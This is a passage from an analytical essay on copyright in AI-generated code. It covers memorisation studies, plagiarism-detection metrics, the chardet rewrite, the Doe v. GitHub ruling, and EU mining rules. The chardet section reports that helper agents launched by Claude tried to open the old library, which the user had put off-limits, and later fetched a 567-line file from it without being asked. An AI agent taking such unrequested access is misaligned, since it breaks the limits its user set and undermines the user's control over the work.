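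A court that followed the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling on Java might call the recursion a creative choice, because simpler tests were available. But Haverbeke published the method for his readers to use, and under *Baker* they may. The order of the tests, the shared flaw and the odd use of recursion can all help prove that a model copied, but a court that applies section 102(b) as written will ignore all three when it decides whether the copy infringes.

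### How often models reproduce training code

In an early study of Copilot, GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions that the tool had made to GitHub employees for runs of at least 60 "words" that also occurred in the training data. The search counted each bracket and punctuation mark as a word and ignored spaces and line breaks. Sixty such words fill about six lines of code on average. The search found 473 suggestions, but many were near-repeats of one another, and others were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task. GitHub removed those and considered the remaining 41 cases recitations. The 2021 paper on Codex, the model behind Copilot, cited this research when it reported that fewer than 0.1% of outputs matched training code.

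Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers who use such a tool on Python all year. GitHub's employees saw one recitation in every ten weeks of use, so the company would get about 100 a week, or 5,000 in a 50-week year. (GitHub's margin of error gives a range of about 3,800 to 7,100.) Recitations would still be only about one in 11,000 suggestions. Of the 41 recited passages, 35 appeared in more than 100 files. If that proportion held, about 730 of the company's 5,000 recitations would involve rarer code. The other 4,270 are not necessarily safe, because code that hundreds of people have copied may still have an owner.

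Later researchers gave models the opening of a real function and examined how they completed it. This produces higher rates of copying than ordinary use because the prompt points the model towards a particular original.

Xu and colleagues set a standard for striking similarity, meaning similarity that is unlikely to arise without copying. They gave a model with public training data the beginnings of 10,000 Python functions it had trained on and 10,000 it almost certainly had not, then compared its answers for the two groups to set the threshold. They tested 14 popular models against this standard, and even the best performers wrote strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases.

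In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write Java methods from popular projects with restrictive licences. They compared the results with the originals using JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. When GPT-4 had only a method's signature and description, 239 of 6,917 methods (3.5%) were likely copies. When it also had the rest of the class, 675 were (almost 10%). So a programmer who has already accepted some copied code may be more likely to receive more of it. When told not to copy any known implementation, GPT-4 showed no sign of recognising when it was copying.

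Meeus and colleagues, whose stricter definition excludes what a model would have written anyway, tested four open models on functions in five languages. The models reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly verbatim. The OLMo model with 32 billion parameters memorised more than the one with 7 billion. Repetition also mattered, as in GitHub's study. The Python functions that the larger model reproduced closely had an average of 4.76 near-copies in the training data, against 0.22 for those it did not reproduce.

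*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on writing whole programs from specifications based on 186 public GitHub projects. Each model worked in an empty folder with no internet connection. The researchers divided its code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and counted how many also occurred in the original project. For Claude Fable 5, more than half of the runs did so on 30 projects, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. The highest share on a single project was 98%. Eight models did not reach half on any project.

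The specifications fixed the names that other programs would use, so some overlap was unavoidable. But the overlap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded about 14%, and it completed 61% of the projects, close to Fable 5's 65%. A model can evidently do this work without reproducing the original. Ding and colleagues work for Meta, whose own model had the lowest maximum overlap, but their measure is simple and they have published their code, so others can check the result.

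### What counts as a match

These rates do not measure infringement, because the researchers did not filter out the parts that copyright does not protect. The matching methods also differ in what they ignore. The table shows the results of applying three of them to copies of `split_bill`, the function that divides a restaurant bill, assuming that no licence or fair use defence applies.

| Copy of `split_bill` | 60 identical words in a row | JPlag | Same results when run | Infringement |
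|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Match | Match | Match | Yes |
| New variable names, same comments | Probably no match | Match | Match | Probably |
| New code for the same method | No match | Probably no match | Match | Probably not |
| Its comments on code that does something else | Probably no match | No match | No match | Possibly |

GitHub's search misses the renamed copy because each new name interrupts the run of identical words. JPlag detects the copy because it compares the structure of the code and ignores names and layout. It therefore also ignores most of what Duan thinks copyright protects. A JPlag match between two long methods is good evidence that one came from the other, but weak evidence that the copier took any expression.

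Comparing how two programs behave when run is even further from the legal test. Meeus and colleagues looked for near-verbatim copies, but also for functions that a model had rewritten in different code with the same behaviour. A coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and counted a match if at least 80% of the results agreed. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions matched in behaviour but differed in text from the original, and did not match when written by the version of the model without the extra training. In one example, the original contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced the same logic in a completely different arrangement.

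Not every such leak infringes American copyright, although Meeus and colleagues treat them all as violations of intellectual property. In Baker v. Selden, Baker had reproduced Selden's system with different columns, and he won. A company that kept its code secret might have a claim under trade secret law, which protects methods, but that doesn't help someone who published her code.

The results also show that matches in text and matches in behavior often disagree. A comparison of text missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the originals, and 66.9% of the functions that did match in text behaved differently. Some of these shared only boilerplate, and others shared docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of a function. A copyright owner might have a better claim over a docstring copied into code that doesn't work than over different code that behaves exactly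 like the original.

How closely a model's output must match the original code matters more when copyright protection is thin. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that memorisation in code models is mostly "fuzzy", meaning the output resembles the training text without matching it exactly. Many of these outputs would not infringe if a court required virtual identity, but some could if it required only substantial similarity. The Copilot case is about a separate rule against removing copyright notices. According to the programmers' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the companies have stopped arguing that only an identical copy can break that rule.

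### Filters that check the output

GitHub ended its 2021 study by promising to tell users when a Copilot suggestion quoted the training data, and where the quotation came from. By 2023, GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, a page advertising Copilot, listed a feature that "blocks suggestions matching public code". Such a filter compares each suggestion with an index of existing code before the user sees it. It is good at stopping long verbatim copies, the clearest kind of infringement.

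The search in GitHub's study was less good at finding short copies. It ignored line breaks, so it would have treated the two versions of `isEven` as the same text, but the function has only about 50 words and the search looked for matches of 60. Missing this copy does no harm, because copyright protects little of `isEven`. The search would also miss a distinctive comment of 30 words, a copy with new variable names, and most translations into another programming language. No filter can recognise code that is missing from its index. GitHub admitted that users could trick its search and that some copies with an obvious source were hard to detect.

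A text filter also blocks a lot of code that anyone may use. After GitHub removed the near-repeats from its 473 matches, 185 were left, and it judged 144 of those to be lists, repetitive sequences and common ways of doing things. Lowering the filter's threshold to catch short comments would block many more such suggestions and make the tool annoying to use.

Another approach is to show users where the code may have come from and let them decide whether to use it. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that looks for the likely origin and licence of generated code. Xu and colleagues found that most models, on their own, gave no licence information for code under copyleft licences, which require modified versions to stay under the same terms. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability to provide it.

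### Rewriting a library under a new licence

The copying discussed so far was accidental. In early March 2026, a programmer named Blanchard deliberately used a model to replace a well-known library, chardet, and put the new version under a different licence. Chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses, such as one for Russian or one for Japanese. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that had kept it out of Python's standard library. Blanchard explains in *chardet rewrite controversy* that he has maintained it since 2012. Working with Claude for five days, he produced version 7.0.0 and released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

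Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Pilgrim as saying that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim thought it irrelevant that the new version was a complete rewrite, because the people behind it had had "ample exposure" to the old code and had not worked in a clean room.

A clean room is a way of imitating a program without copying it. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification, and lawyers usually check that nothing else passes between them. Altai did something similar when it assigned eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR to rewrite the copied parts. If the new program still resembles the old one, the owner will struggle to prove copying, because the second team had no access to the original. The similarities must come from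 the specification, the demands of the task or chance.

Neither side of Blanchard's process met this condition. He wrote the specification after more than a decade of working on the code, and Claude had trained on that code. He started in an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the old version or use any code under the LGPL. On the first day, a helper agent launched by Claude tried to open his copy of the old library, and he blocked it. He later directed Claude to three files that were almost entirely his own work. In another session, two days after the detection code was finished, helper agents fetched a 567-line file from the old version, without his asking, to check how some of its settings behaved. The copying was probably lawful, because the LGPL lets anyone copy and study the code, but it meant that no one could claim Claude had worked without access.

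Blanchard therefore relies on comparing the two programs. Using JPlag, he found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%, compared with a maximum of 80% between version 6.0.0 and its predecessor. The three matching passages were import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that JPlag had misidentified. The new program also has a different design, eliminating candidates in 12 successive stages, whereas the old one ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the most confident.

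He also asked Claude to describe the old program from memory. Claude described the overall design correctly, but it got some details wrong and made up names for three steps that had only numbers in the source. It remembered much of the method, which anyone may use, but its memory of the wording was much less reliable.

On this evidence, Pilgrim's copyright argument looks weak. Exposure proves access, but someone who has read a program may still write another that does the same job if she doesn't take its expression. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material from earlier versions of chardet in the new one. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker says this analysis is probably right.

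Corbet's doubt about the scores is a better objection. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different language, the similarity score would be low, but most people would still say the new code derived from the old. A model could also restyle a program until JPlag found no similarity, as Karl did with FrostWatch. A translation or a disguise would have kept the old design, so Blanchard's strongest evidence is that the design is new. He chose the tests himself and had an interest in the result, but he has published the full transcripts. No court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite when he wrote his account.

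Meeker suggests that AI can make clean rooms easier by serving as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person responsible for the new code. Results from Ding and colleagues cast doubt on that neutrality. Blanchard appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6, which never matched more than about a third of any original in their test. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, matched more than half of the original on 24 projects, also working only from the specification. Someone who repeated Blanchard's process with a newer model could reproduce much of the old library without anyone opening its source files.

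Suppose Priya wants a replacement for `split_bill`. She writes that the function should divide a bill in proportion to what each diner ordered and give any spare cents to those who ordered most. She doesn't mention crumbs or hunger. If the model returns code with the comment "The hungriest diners pick up the crumbs", the wording can only have come from its training data. Human programmers would have avoided this by working from a clean specification with no access to the original. With the model, Priya or somebody else has to look at the original to check the output.

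She could avoid the problem by using a model that had never trained on the function. Some open-model developers publish their training data, so she could search it for the original and near-copies before starting. If she found none, the model would be much like the second team in a clean room.

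## Do open-source licences reach what copyright leaves free?

Pilgrim thought Blanchard had no right to change chardet's licence. An open-source licence gets most of its force from copyright, so whether he was right depends on whether the new version contains anything his copyright covers. Programmers whose licensed code has been used to train AI face the same difficulty.

### Permission with conditions

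An open-source licence lets everyone copy a program as long as they meet its conditions. The MIT licence's main condition is that the copyright notice and the licence text "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The GPL, a copyleft licence, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to put it under the GPL and supply the source code.

For years it was unclear what copyright owners who licensed their software for free could do when someone ignored the licence's conditions. The Federal Circuit answered that question in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that wrote software for programming the decoder chips in model locomotives. Matthew Katzer's company copied the project's files describing various makers' chips into a competing commercial product. It left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and a description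 of its changes, all of which the project's licence required.

The trial judge treated these requirements as promises. The usual remedy for a broken promise is money to cover the loss, which is hard to prove when the software is free. The Federal Circuit held that they were conditions, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. Someone who doesn't meet a condition has no permission to copy, so the copying infringes copyright and a court can order it to stop.

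Copyright owners cannot make every breach of a licence an infringement. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the maker of World of Warcraft argued that players infringed its copyright by using Glider, a program that played for them, because the game's terms banned such programs. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise a software company could make anything it disliked into copyright infringement. Copyright gives no exclusive right to use a method, so a programmer could not sue for infringement if someone used her algorithm without giving the credit her licence required.

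### Taking things from licensed code

Suppose `split_bill` had been published under version 3 of the GPL. A programmer who read it and wrote her own function with the same rule for the spare cents would need no permission to use the rule, so she wouldn't have to accept the GPL or release her function under it. The GPL's drafters allowed for this when they defined modifying a program as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". They also wrote that the licence acknowledges fair use.

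The same is true of a convention such as indenting by four spaces, and probably of the name `split_bill`, although copyright might protect a large set of such names under the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling on Java.

Programs that call GPL code are more controversial. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, has long maintained that a program linked to a GPL library generally has to be released under the GPL too. A Ninth Circuit ruling in a dispute between Oracle and Rimini, which sells support to users of Oracle's software, makes that harder to argue. According to *Interoperable or Infringing*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the court held that a program doesn't become a derivative work merely by working with another, even if it works with nothing else, and that it has to copy or incorporate some of the other program. Someone who ships the GPL library with her own program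 still copies the library and needs the licence to do so.

A company that puts a whole file in a training set copies protected expression, so it needs either permission or fair use. The licence may already give permission. Version 3 of the GPL lets people make and run copies that they don't pass on to others "without conditions", provided they haven't lost the licence by breaking it. A company could argue that this covers a private training set, and that its obligations begin only when it distributes something containing the code. The MIT licence could be harder to satisfy, because it requires all copies, including private ones, to keep the copyright and permission notices. A company that deleted the notices while preparing its data would have trouble relying on it. Many public repositories have no licence, so their owners have given no general permission to copy.

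These arguments are untested, since AI companies have mostly relied on fair use. If training is fair use, copyright law doesn't require the companies to have a licence or follow its conditions.

### The Copilot lawsuit

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and they alleged that Copilot reproduced such code without the required names, notices and licence terms. One of them, Doe 2, who had used the GPL, alleged in a passage of the complaint that HackerNoon reposted that Copilot had produced a nearly verbatim copy of code that appeared in only one place on GitHub.

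Their first complaint made twelve claims, including fraud, negligence and breach of California's privacy law. BakerHostetler's *The Copilot Litigation*, a law firm's page on the case, points out that none was for copyright infringement, direct or indirect. An infringement suit would have had drawbacks, because American authors must register their works before suing, each programmer would have had to show that Copilot took protected expression, and the companies would have argued fair use.

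The programmers relied instead on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects copyright management information, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. Section 1202(b) forbids people to remove or alter this information intentionally, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe or hide an infringement. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, points out that the section has no fair use defence.

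Damages can also be very large, at $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. In their first complaint, the plaintiffs assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one suggestion that broke the section in three ways, and calculated damages of at least $9 billion.

This is what happened to the claims:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Never made |
| Removing copyright information, section 1202(b) | Dismissed in January 2024, and for good in June 2024; the Ninth Circuit affirmed in September 2026 |
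| Unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence and interference with business | Dismissed in January 2024 because federal copyright law overrides them |
| Civil conspiracy and a declaration of rights | Dismissed for good in May 2023 |
| Breach of contract | Two claims remain before the trial court |

Judge Jon Tigar at first let the section 1202(b) claim proceed, but he dismissed it in January 2024 because he thought the section applied only to identical copies, and the programmers' own examples showed Copilot producing altered versions. They had "effectively pleaded themselves out" of the claim (quoted in Skadden, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight*, 2024). The programmers tried again, citing research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues to argue that verbatim copies would become more common as models grew, but Tigar was not persuaded. In September 2024 he allowed an immediate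 appeal on whether the section requires copies to be identical, which lawyers call "identicality" (explained in Sinatra, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, 2024).

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The appeals court ruled for the companies in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel.

Miller's panel first held that the programmers could sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. A federal court hears only people who have suffered a concrete injury or face a real risk of one, and a programmer whose code is among billions of lines may never find out whether Copilot has given it to anyone. Tigar had let three of the five programmers seek damages and the other two seek only an order against future harm, according to a case summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.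 In New York, a judge had dismissed a section 1202 suit by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI in 2024 because she saw no such injury. The Second Circuit scheduled argument in the Raw Story case for March 2026, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

The programmers lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". Suppose the file containing `split_bill` begins with its author's name and a copyright notice. If someone deletes those lines and posts the file, she has removed copyright information from a copy. But Miller reasoned that Copilot generates new code that never had the notice. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes Miller's statement that someone who creates a new work and leaves out the information "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything".

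Tigar had compared the output with the original, while Miller looked at what the defendant had done to the notice. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology industry association that filed a brief for the defendants, the court accepted that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. A company therefore can't escape the section just by changing a few variable names.

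The reasoning is least convincing for verbatim output. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code. If it returned all 40 lines of `split_bill`, it would be odd to call them a new work just because software had produced them one token at a time. A photocopy made with the notice covered up never had the notice on it either. The best answer is that copyright owners can already sue for infringement over unauthorised copies, and section 1202 adds a penalty for something else. But these programmers had not sued for infringement, so that answer doesn't help them much.

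The programmers also argued that the companies removed the notices from files while preparing them for training. This theory fits the word "remove" much better, because the files were existing copies. The court refused to consider it because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given enough notice that they meant to pursue it. Vaughan-Nichols quotes the court as saying that the "complaint is not about training."

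Another programmer can still bring a claim for removing copyright information. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in New York let claims against OpenAI for intentionally removing such information go forward. A judge in California dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed it from art used for training, but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Coding agents may raise the problem in another form. An agent that opens a licensed file and copies a function from it without the header has handled a real copy with a notice on it, which looks more like removal than anything the programmers alleged about Copilot's output.

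Even a good claim of removal is subject to the limits on software copyright, because section 1202 applies only if the removal would help someone infringe, and nobody infringes by copying what copyright leaves free. OpenAI made this argument early in the case, in a filing that HackerNoon reposted. It objected that the programmers had not alleged copying of protected expression, and it cited merger and scènes à faire. If Copilot had taken Haverbeke's `isEven` from a file with his name at the top, leaving out the name would probably not have broken section 1202, because he can own so little of the function.

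Fair use can matter in the same way, though the section doesn't mention it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria rejected a claim over Meta's removal of copyright information from books, reasoning that the removal couldn't have concealed an infringement if the training was fair use.

### Reactions to the ruling

The programmers' opponents included groups that often criticise technology companies. One of them, the digital rights group EFF (2025), had told the court that section 1202 did not create a freestanding right of attribution, and that such a right could burden anyone who writes something similar to an existing work. The programmers denied asking for such a right in their *Appellants' Reply Brief*. On the day of the ruling, EFF's Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. The Authors Guild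 and several publishers' associations had supported the programmers.

The court did not decide whether training is fair use, although CCIA's brief had also argued that it is. CCIA therefore overstated the ruling when it announced that the court had saved AI training and adopted CCIA's position. It concedes that AI-generated code can still lead to liability.

People who work on open-source licensing were disappointed but stressed that the decision was narrow. Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had not decided whether the companies had honoured the programmers' licences. Karen Sandler, of the Software Freedom Conservancy, said it was "very easy to overread this decision" and that the court had left open whether generating the code could infringe.

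### Can a contract protect a method?

The programmers' remaining claims are for breach of contract. If a licence is also a contract, the licensor might be able to enforce a promise about things copyright leaves free. The main obstacle is section 301 of the Copyright Act, which preempts, or overrides, state-law rights equivalent to copyright.

Federal copyright law preempts a state-law claim that meets two conditions. First, the claim must concern the kind of work that copyright covers. Most courts include a whole program, even its unprotected methods, because otherwise a state could protect what Congress had left free. Second, the right claimed must be equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Judge Tigar dismissed claims such as unjust enrichment and negligence on this ground because they were in substance complaints about copying. Contract claims are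 harder to classify because a contract requires a promise, and courts disagree about whether that makes them different enough to avoid preemption.

The leading case for enforcing contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which concerned phone listings like those in *Feist*. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 directories, and sold it to consumers under a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for a fee. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, even though it assumed that the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit went further and enforced a ban on reverse engineering, the kind of study that had been fair use in *Sega*. Judge Timothy Dyk objected in dissent that any seller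 could abolish fair use by printing such a term on the package.

Other courts have been less willing. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a ban on decompiling a program, because the Louisiana statute that authorised such bans conflicted with federal copyright law. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it doesn't own, sued Google for showing its transcriptions, and the Second Circuit rejected the claim in an unpublished 2022 ruling. Genius's terms of service only forbade copying, and the court held that a promise not to copy was equivalent to copyright.

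The Ninth Circuit, where the Copilot case is, distinguishes copying from use. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), it upheld a licence that let customers use the output of Altera's chip-design software only with Altera's chips. Under that distinction, section 301 may preempt a promise not to copy a file, because the promise resembles copyright. A promise not to use the method in the file may survive, because it gives the owner a right that copyright doesn't. A judge could still refuse to enforce that promise because it obstructs Congress's plan to leave methods free. Judge Alsup reasoned similarly in 2024, when he held that X, the social network, could not use its terms to stop a company collecting public posts by X's users.

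The better view is that a negotiated promise not to use a method should usually be enforceable. Businesses routinely share secrets on such terms, and such a promise leaves everyone else free to discover the method. A notice attached to a public file is different, because if it bound everyone who read the file, it would have almost the same effect as the monopoly that Selden's widow wanted, and Easterbrook's distinction in *ProCD* between copyright and contract would largely disappear.

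Open-source licences seldom try to restrict what copyright leaves free. Under the GPL, people need not accept the licence to receive or run a copy. The Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licences that forbid particular uses, which would rule out a ban on AI training. The contract claims that have succeeded involve something besides copying. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California let a developer sue a company for breaking the GPL's requirement to release source code, because copyright alone would not have imposed that duty.

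The Copilot programmers can argue that attribution is a similar duty, but they first have to show that the companies agreed to the licences. OpenAI can reply that if its copying was fair use, or the output contained only unprotected code, it needed no permission and so accepted no licence. GitHub can also point to its own terms, which its users accepted. According to WIPO's summary, these let GitHub "parse" users' code and make incidental copies needed to provide its service, "including improving the Service over time". The judge would have to decide whether building Copilot counts as improving the service. Even if it does, GitHub cannot rely on those terms for code uploaded by someone who had no right to grant that permission.

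## How do other legal systems treat code and AI training?

Most countries have agreed to apply a rule very similar to Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act. The TRIPS agreement of 1994 sets minimum standards of intellectual property law for members of the World Trade Organization. Under Article 9(2), copyright covers expressions but not "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". Article 2 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 uses almost the same words.

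TRIPS also requires members to protect programs, in source or object code, as literary works. Every member therefore has to protect code while leaving methods of operation free, the same puzzle Duan found in American law. Neither treaty sets out how to do both. The treaties bind governments, and programmers can rarely sue under them, so the answer depends on each country's own statute. Article 13 of TRIPS limits the exceptions a country may make to copyright. An exception must cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. These conditions, known as the three-step test, also apply to exceptions for AI training.

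### The European Software Directive

The European Union answered more questions about the limits of software copyright by statute than Congress did. Its Software Directive (2009/24/EC) reissues a 1991 law that every member state had to adopt. Article 1(2) protects "the expression in any form of a computer program" but not the ideas and principles behind any part of it, including its interfaces.

Article 5(3) of the directive also lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study or test how it works to find the ideas behind it. She may do this only through acts she is already allowed to perform, such as running or storing the program. Article 6 lets her decompile a program if she can't otherwise get the information she needs to make her own program work with it. She may decompile only the parts she needs, and may not use what she learns to write a program with substantially similar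 expression.

Accolade would probably have met these conditions. *Sega* allows disassembly for any legitimate reason, while Article 6 allows it only for interoperability. But European users have more protection against restrictive contracts, because Article 8 voids any term that takes away these rights. An American seller may be able to enforce a ban on reverse engineering, as in *Bowers v. Baystate*.

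An AI company might argue that training is a way of studying stored programs to find their ideas, which Article 5(3) of the EU Software Directive allows. The argument is weak because the article covers studying how a program functions, and training processes a program's text without running it.

### Three rulings on what counts as a program

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted Article 1(2) in three cases and ruled against the owner on the scope of the program each time.

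The first, in 2010, involved a Czech association, BSA, that wanted a licence to manage software copyright for its owners. The Czech courts asked whether the directive protects a graphic user interface, meaning the windows, menus and icons on the screen. The Court held that it does not, because nobody can reproduce a program from its interface. Ordinary copyright may still protect an interface that is its author's own intellectual creation, but not the features dictated by their technical function. The Court's reasoning on this point resembles the American merger doctrine.

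*SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) arose from the same rivalry that later produced the Federal Circuit's ruling on SAS's input formats. World Programming bought copies of a teaching version of SAS's software, watched how it behaved, and wrote a program that ran customers' existing SAS scripts. Nobody suggested it had seen SAS's source code. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Software Directive does not protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let companies monopolise ideas and hold back technical progress.

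The Court left owners two possible claims. Someone who obtains the source code for a language or file format and uses it to make a similar one may infringe, and ordinary copyright might protect the language or format as a separate work. The Court also held that copyright can protect the choice, order and combination of words in a user manual, but not single keywords or commands. The English courts then rejected SAS's claims over the program but found that World Programming had copied from SAS's manual in writing its own.

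SAS also sued in North Carolina over the teaching version's licence, and a jury found breach of contract and fraud. The court tripled the damages to about $79 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2017. In Europe, World Programming could rely on Articles 5(3) and 8 to study the program whatever the licence said.

*Sony v. Datel* (2024) concerned cheat software for Sony's PlayStation Portable that gave players of a racing game unlimited use of the turbo boost. Datel's software did not change the game's code. It changed variables, the values that the game kept in memory while running, such as how much boost a player had used. Sony argued that this altered its program. The Court held that the directive does not protect the content of these variables, because nobody could reproduce the program from them. The German court that had referred the question ruled for Datel in 2025.

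These rulings use a different test from *Altai*. American judges start with the code and remove what is functional. The Court of Justice protects whatever would let someone reproduce the program, which includes source and object code but not what the program does, shows or stores while running. Ines, who wrote her own greenhouse program with the same names, log format and method as FrostWatch, therefore has a strong case in Europe, while Karl, who sold a disguised copy, has a weak one. The directive gives owners control over translating and altering a program, and the Court has not excluded functional choices in the code's text from protection. European law thus avoids the most awkward result of Duan's theory, but the drawback is that it protects some creative choices about how a program works.

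### Mining, and how to refuse it

The limits on protecting ideas and functions do not excuse the copying involved in building a training set, because a company that saves `split_bill` copies its source code. European law has a list of exceptions rather than a general fair use defence, and two exceptions in the 2019 copyright directive (2019/790) cover text and data mining. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends.

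Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved the right. Only Article 4 covers computer programs, because Article 3 does not mention the rights in the Software Directive. So a university doing scientific research can mine a repository's README file, which is ordinary prose, even if the owner objects, but it can't mine the source code if she has reserved that right.

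Article 4 allows a company to copy files to which it has lawful access and keep them for as long as the mining requires. It also covers alterations, which would help Olga, who stripped out the comments before training. It doesn't cover distribution, so a company that publishes its dataset needs permission. The EU's separate exception for temporary technical copies does not extend to programs, which makes Article 4 more important for code than for novels. If Article 4 applies, the company does not need a licence to mine the code, so the conditions in the MIT licence or the GPL do not restrict the mining.

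The result depends much more on whether the owner has opted out than on whether the code is functional. For work published online, Article 4 gives machine-readable means as an example of a proper opt-out. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should avoid. A newspaper that runs its own site can use this file, but the programmer who wrote `split_bill` can't, because GitHub controls the robots.txt for its site. She could put a notice at the top of her file or in the repository, but the company might not look there, and somebody else's copy might leave it out.

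Whether ordinary English counts as machine-readable is unsettled. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that it might, in a case about the LAION image dataset. An appeals court took a stricter view in December 2025, but the notice it considered dated from 2021, when software was worse at reading English. Today a company selling a model that reads code would find it hard to argue that the model couldn't read "Do not use this file to train AI". An open-source licence alone is a weaker reservation, since it grants permission and usually doesn't mention mining.

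In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) considers opt-outs a workable compromise but wants clear criteria and standard machine-readable signals. These would also help programmers if the standard covers single repositories as well as whole websites.

### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the court's first case on the subject. Like Company reported on one of its news sites that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to a Hungarian lake, and a user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, details that were not in the article. Like Company sued Google over the training of its models and over the chatbot's answers, relying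 on a special right that the 2019 directive gives to press publishers, not on copyright.

In a case between Like Company and Google, a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Maciej Szpunar, who had also advised the Court in *Sony v. Datel*, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 as advocate general, an official who advises the judges before they decide. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. But he added that training on protected works is generally lawful under the mining exception.

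The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that training involves acts of reproduction and so needs an exception, and finds that the three-step test doesn't require a narrower reading of Article 4. Szpunar describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), his conditions are that a company may not collect works from plainly illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and must respect opt-outs. These can include robots.txt, and even a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. On that reasoning, a clear notice in a repository should count as an opt-out.

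In assessing the chatbot's answers, Szpunar said that the publisher's right covers the form of an article but not the facts in it. When the chatbot had lawful access, its answer infringes only if it reuses the form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Like Company's example probably does not meet this test for infringement.

The press publishers' right doesn't cover code, but a coding agent that fetches a repository to answer a question does something similar. If a court applied the same test, the agent could explain or reimplement the rule for the spare cents, but could not hand over the 40 lines with their comments. The part of the test about needing the original fits code less well. A restaurant that gets a working billing component in entirely new code no longer needs Tomas's, even though the agent took none of his expression, so a court would have to require,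 as Szpunar does, that the form itself be recognisable. His opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

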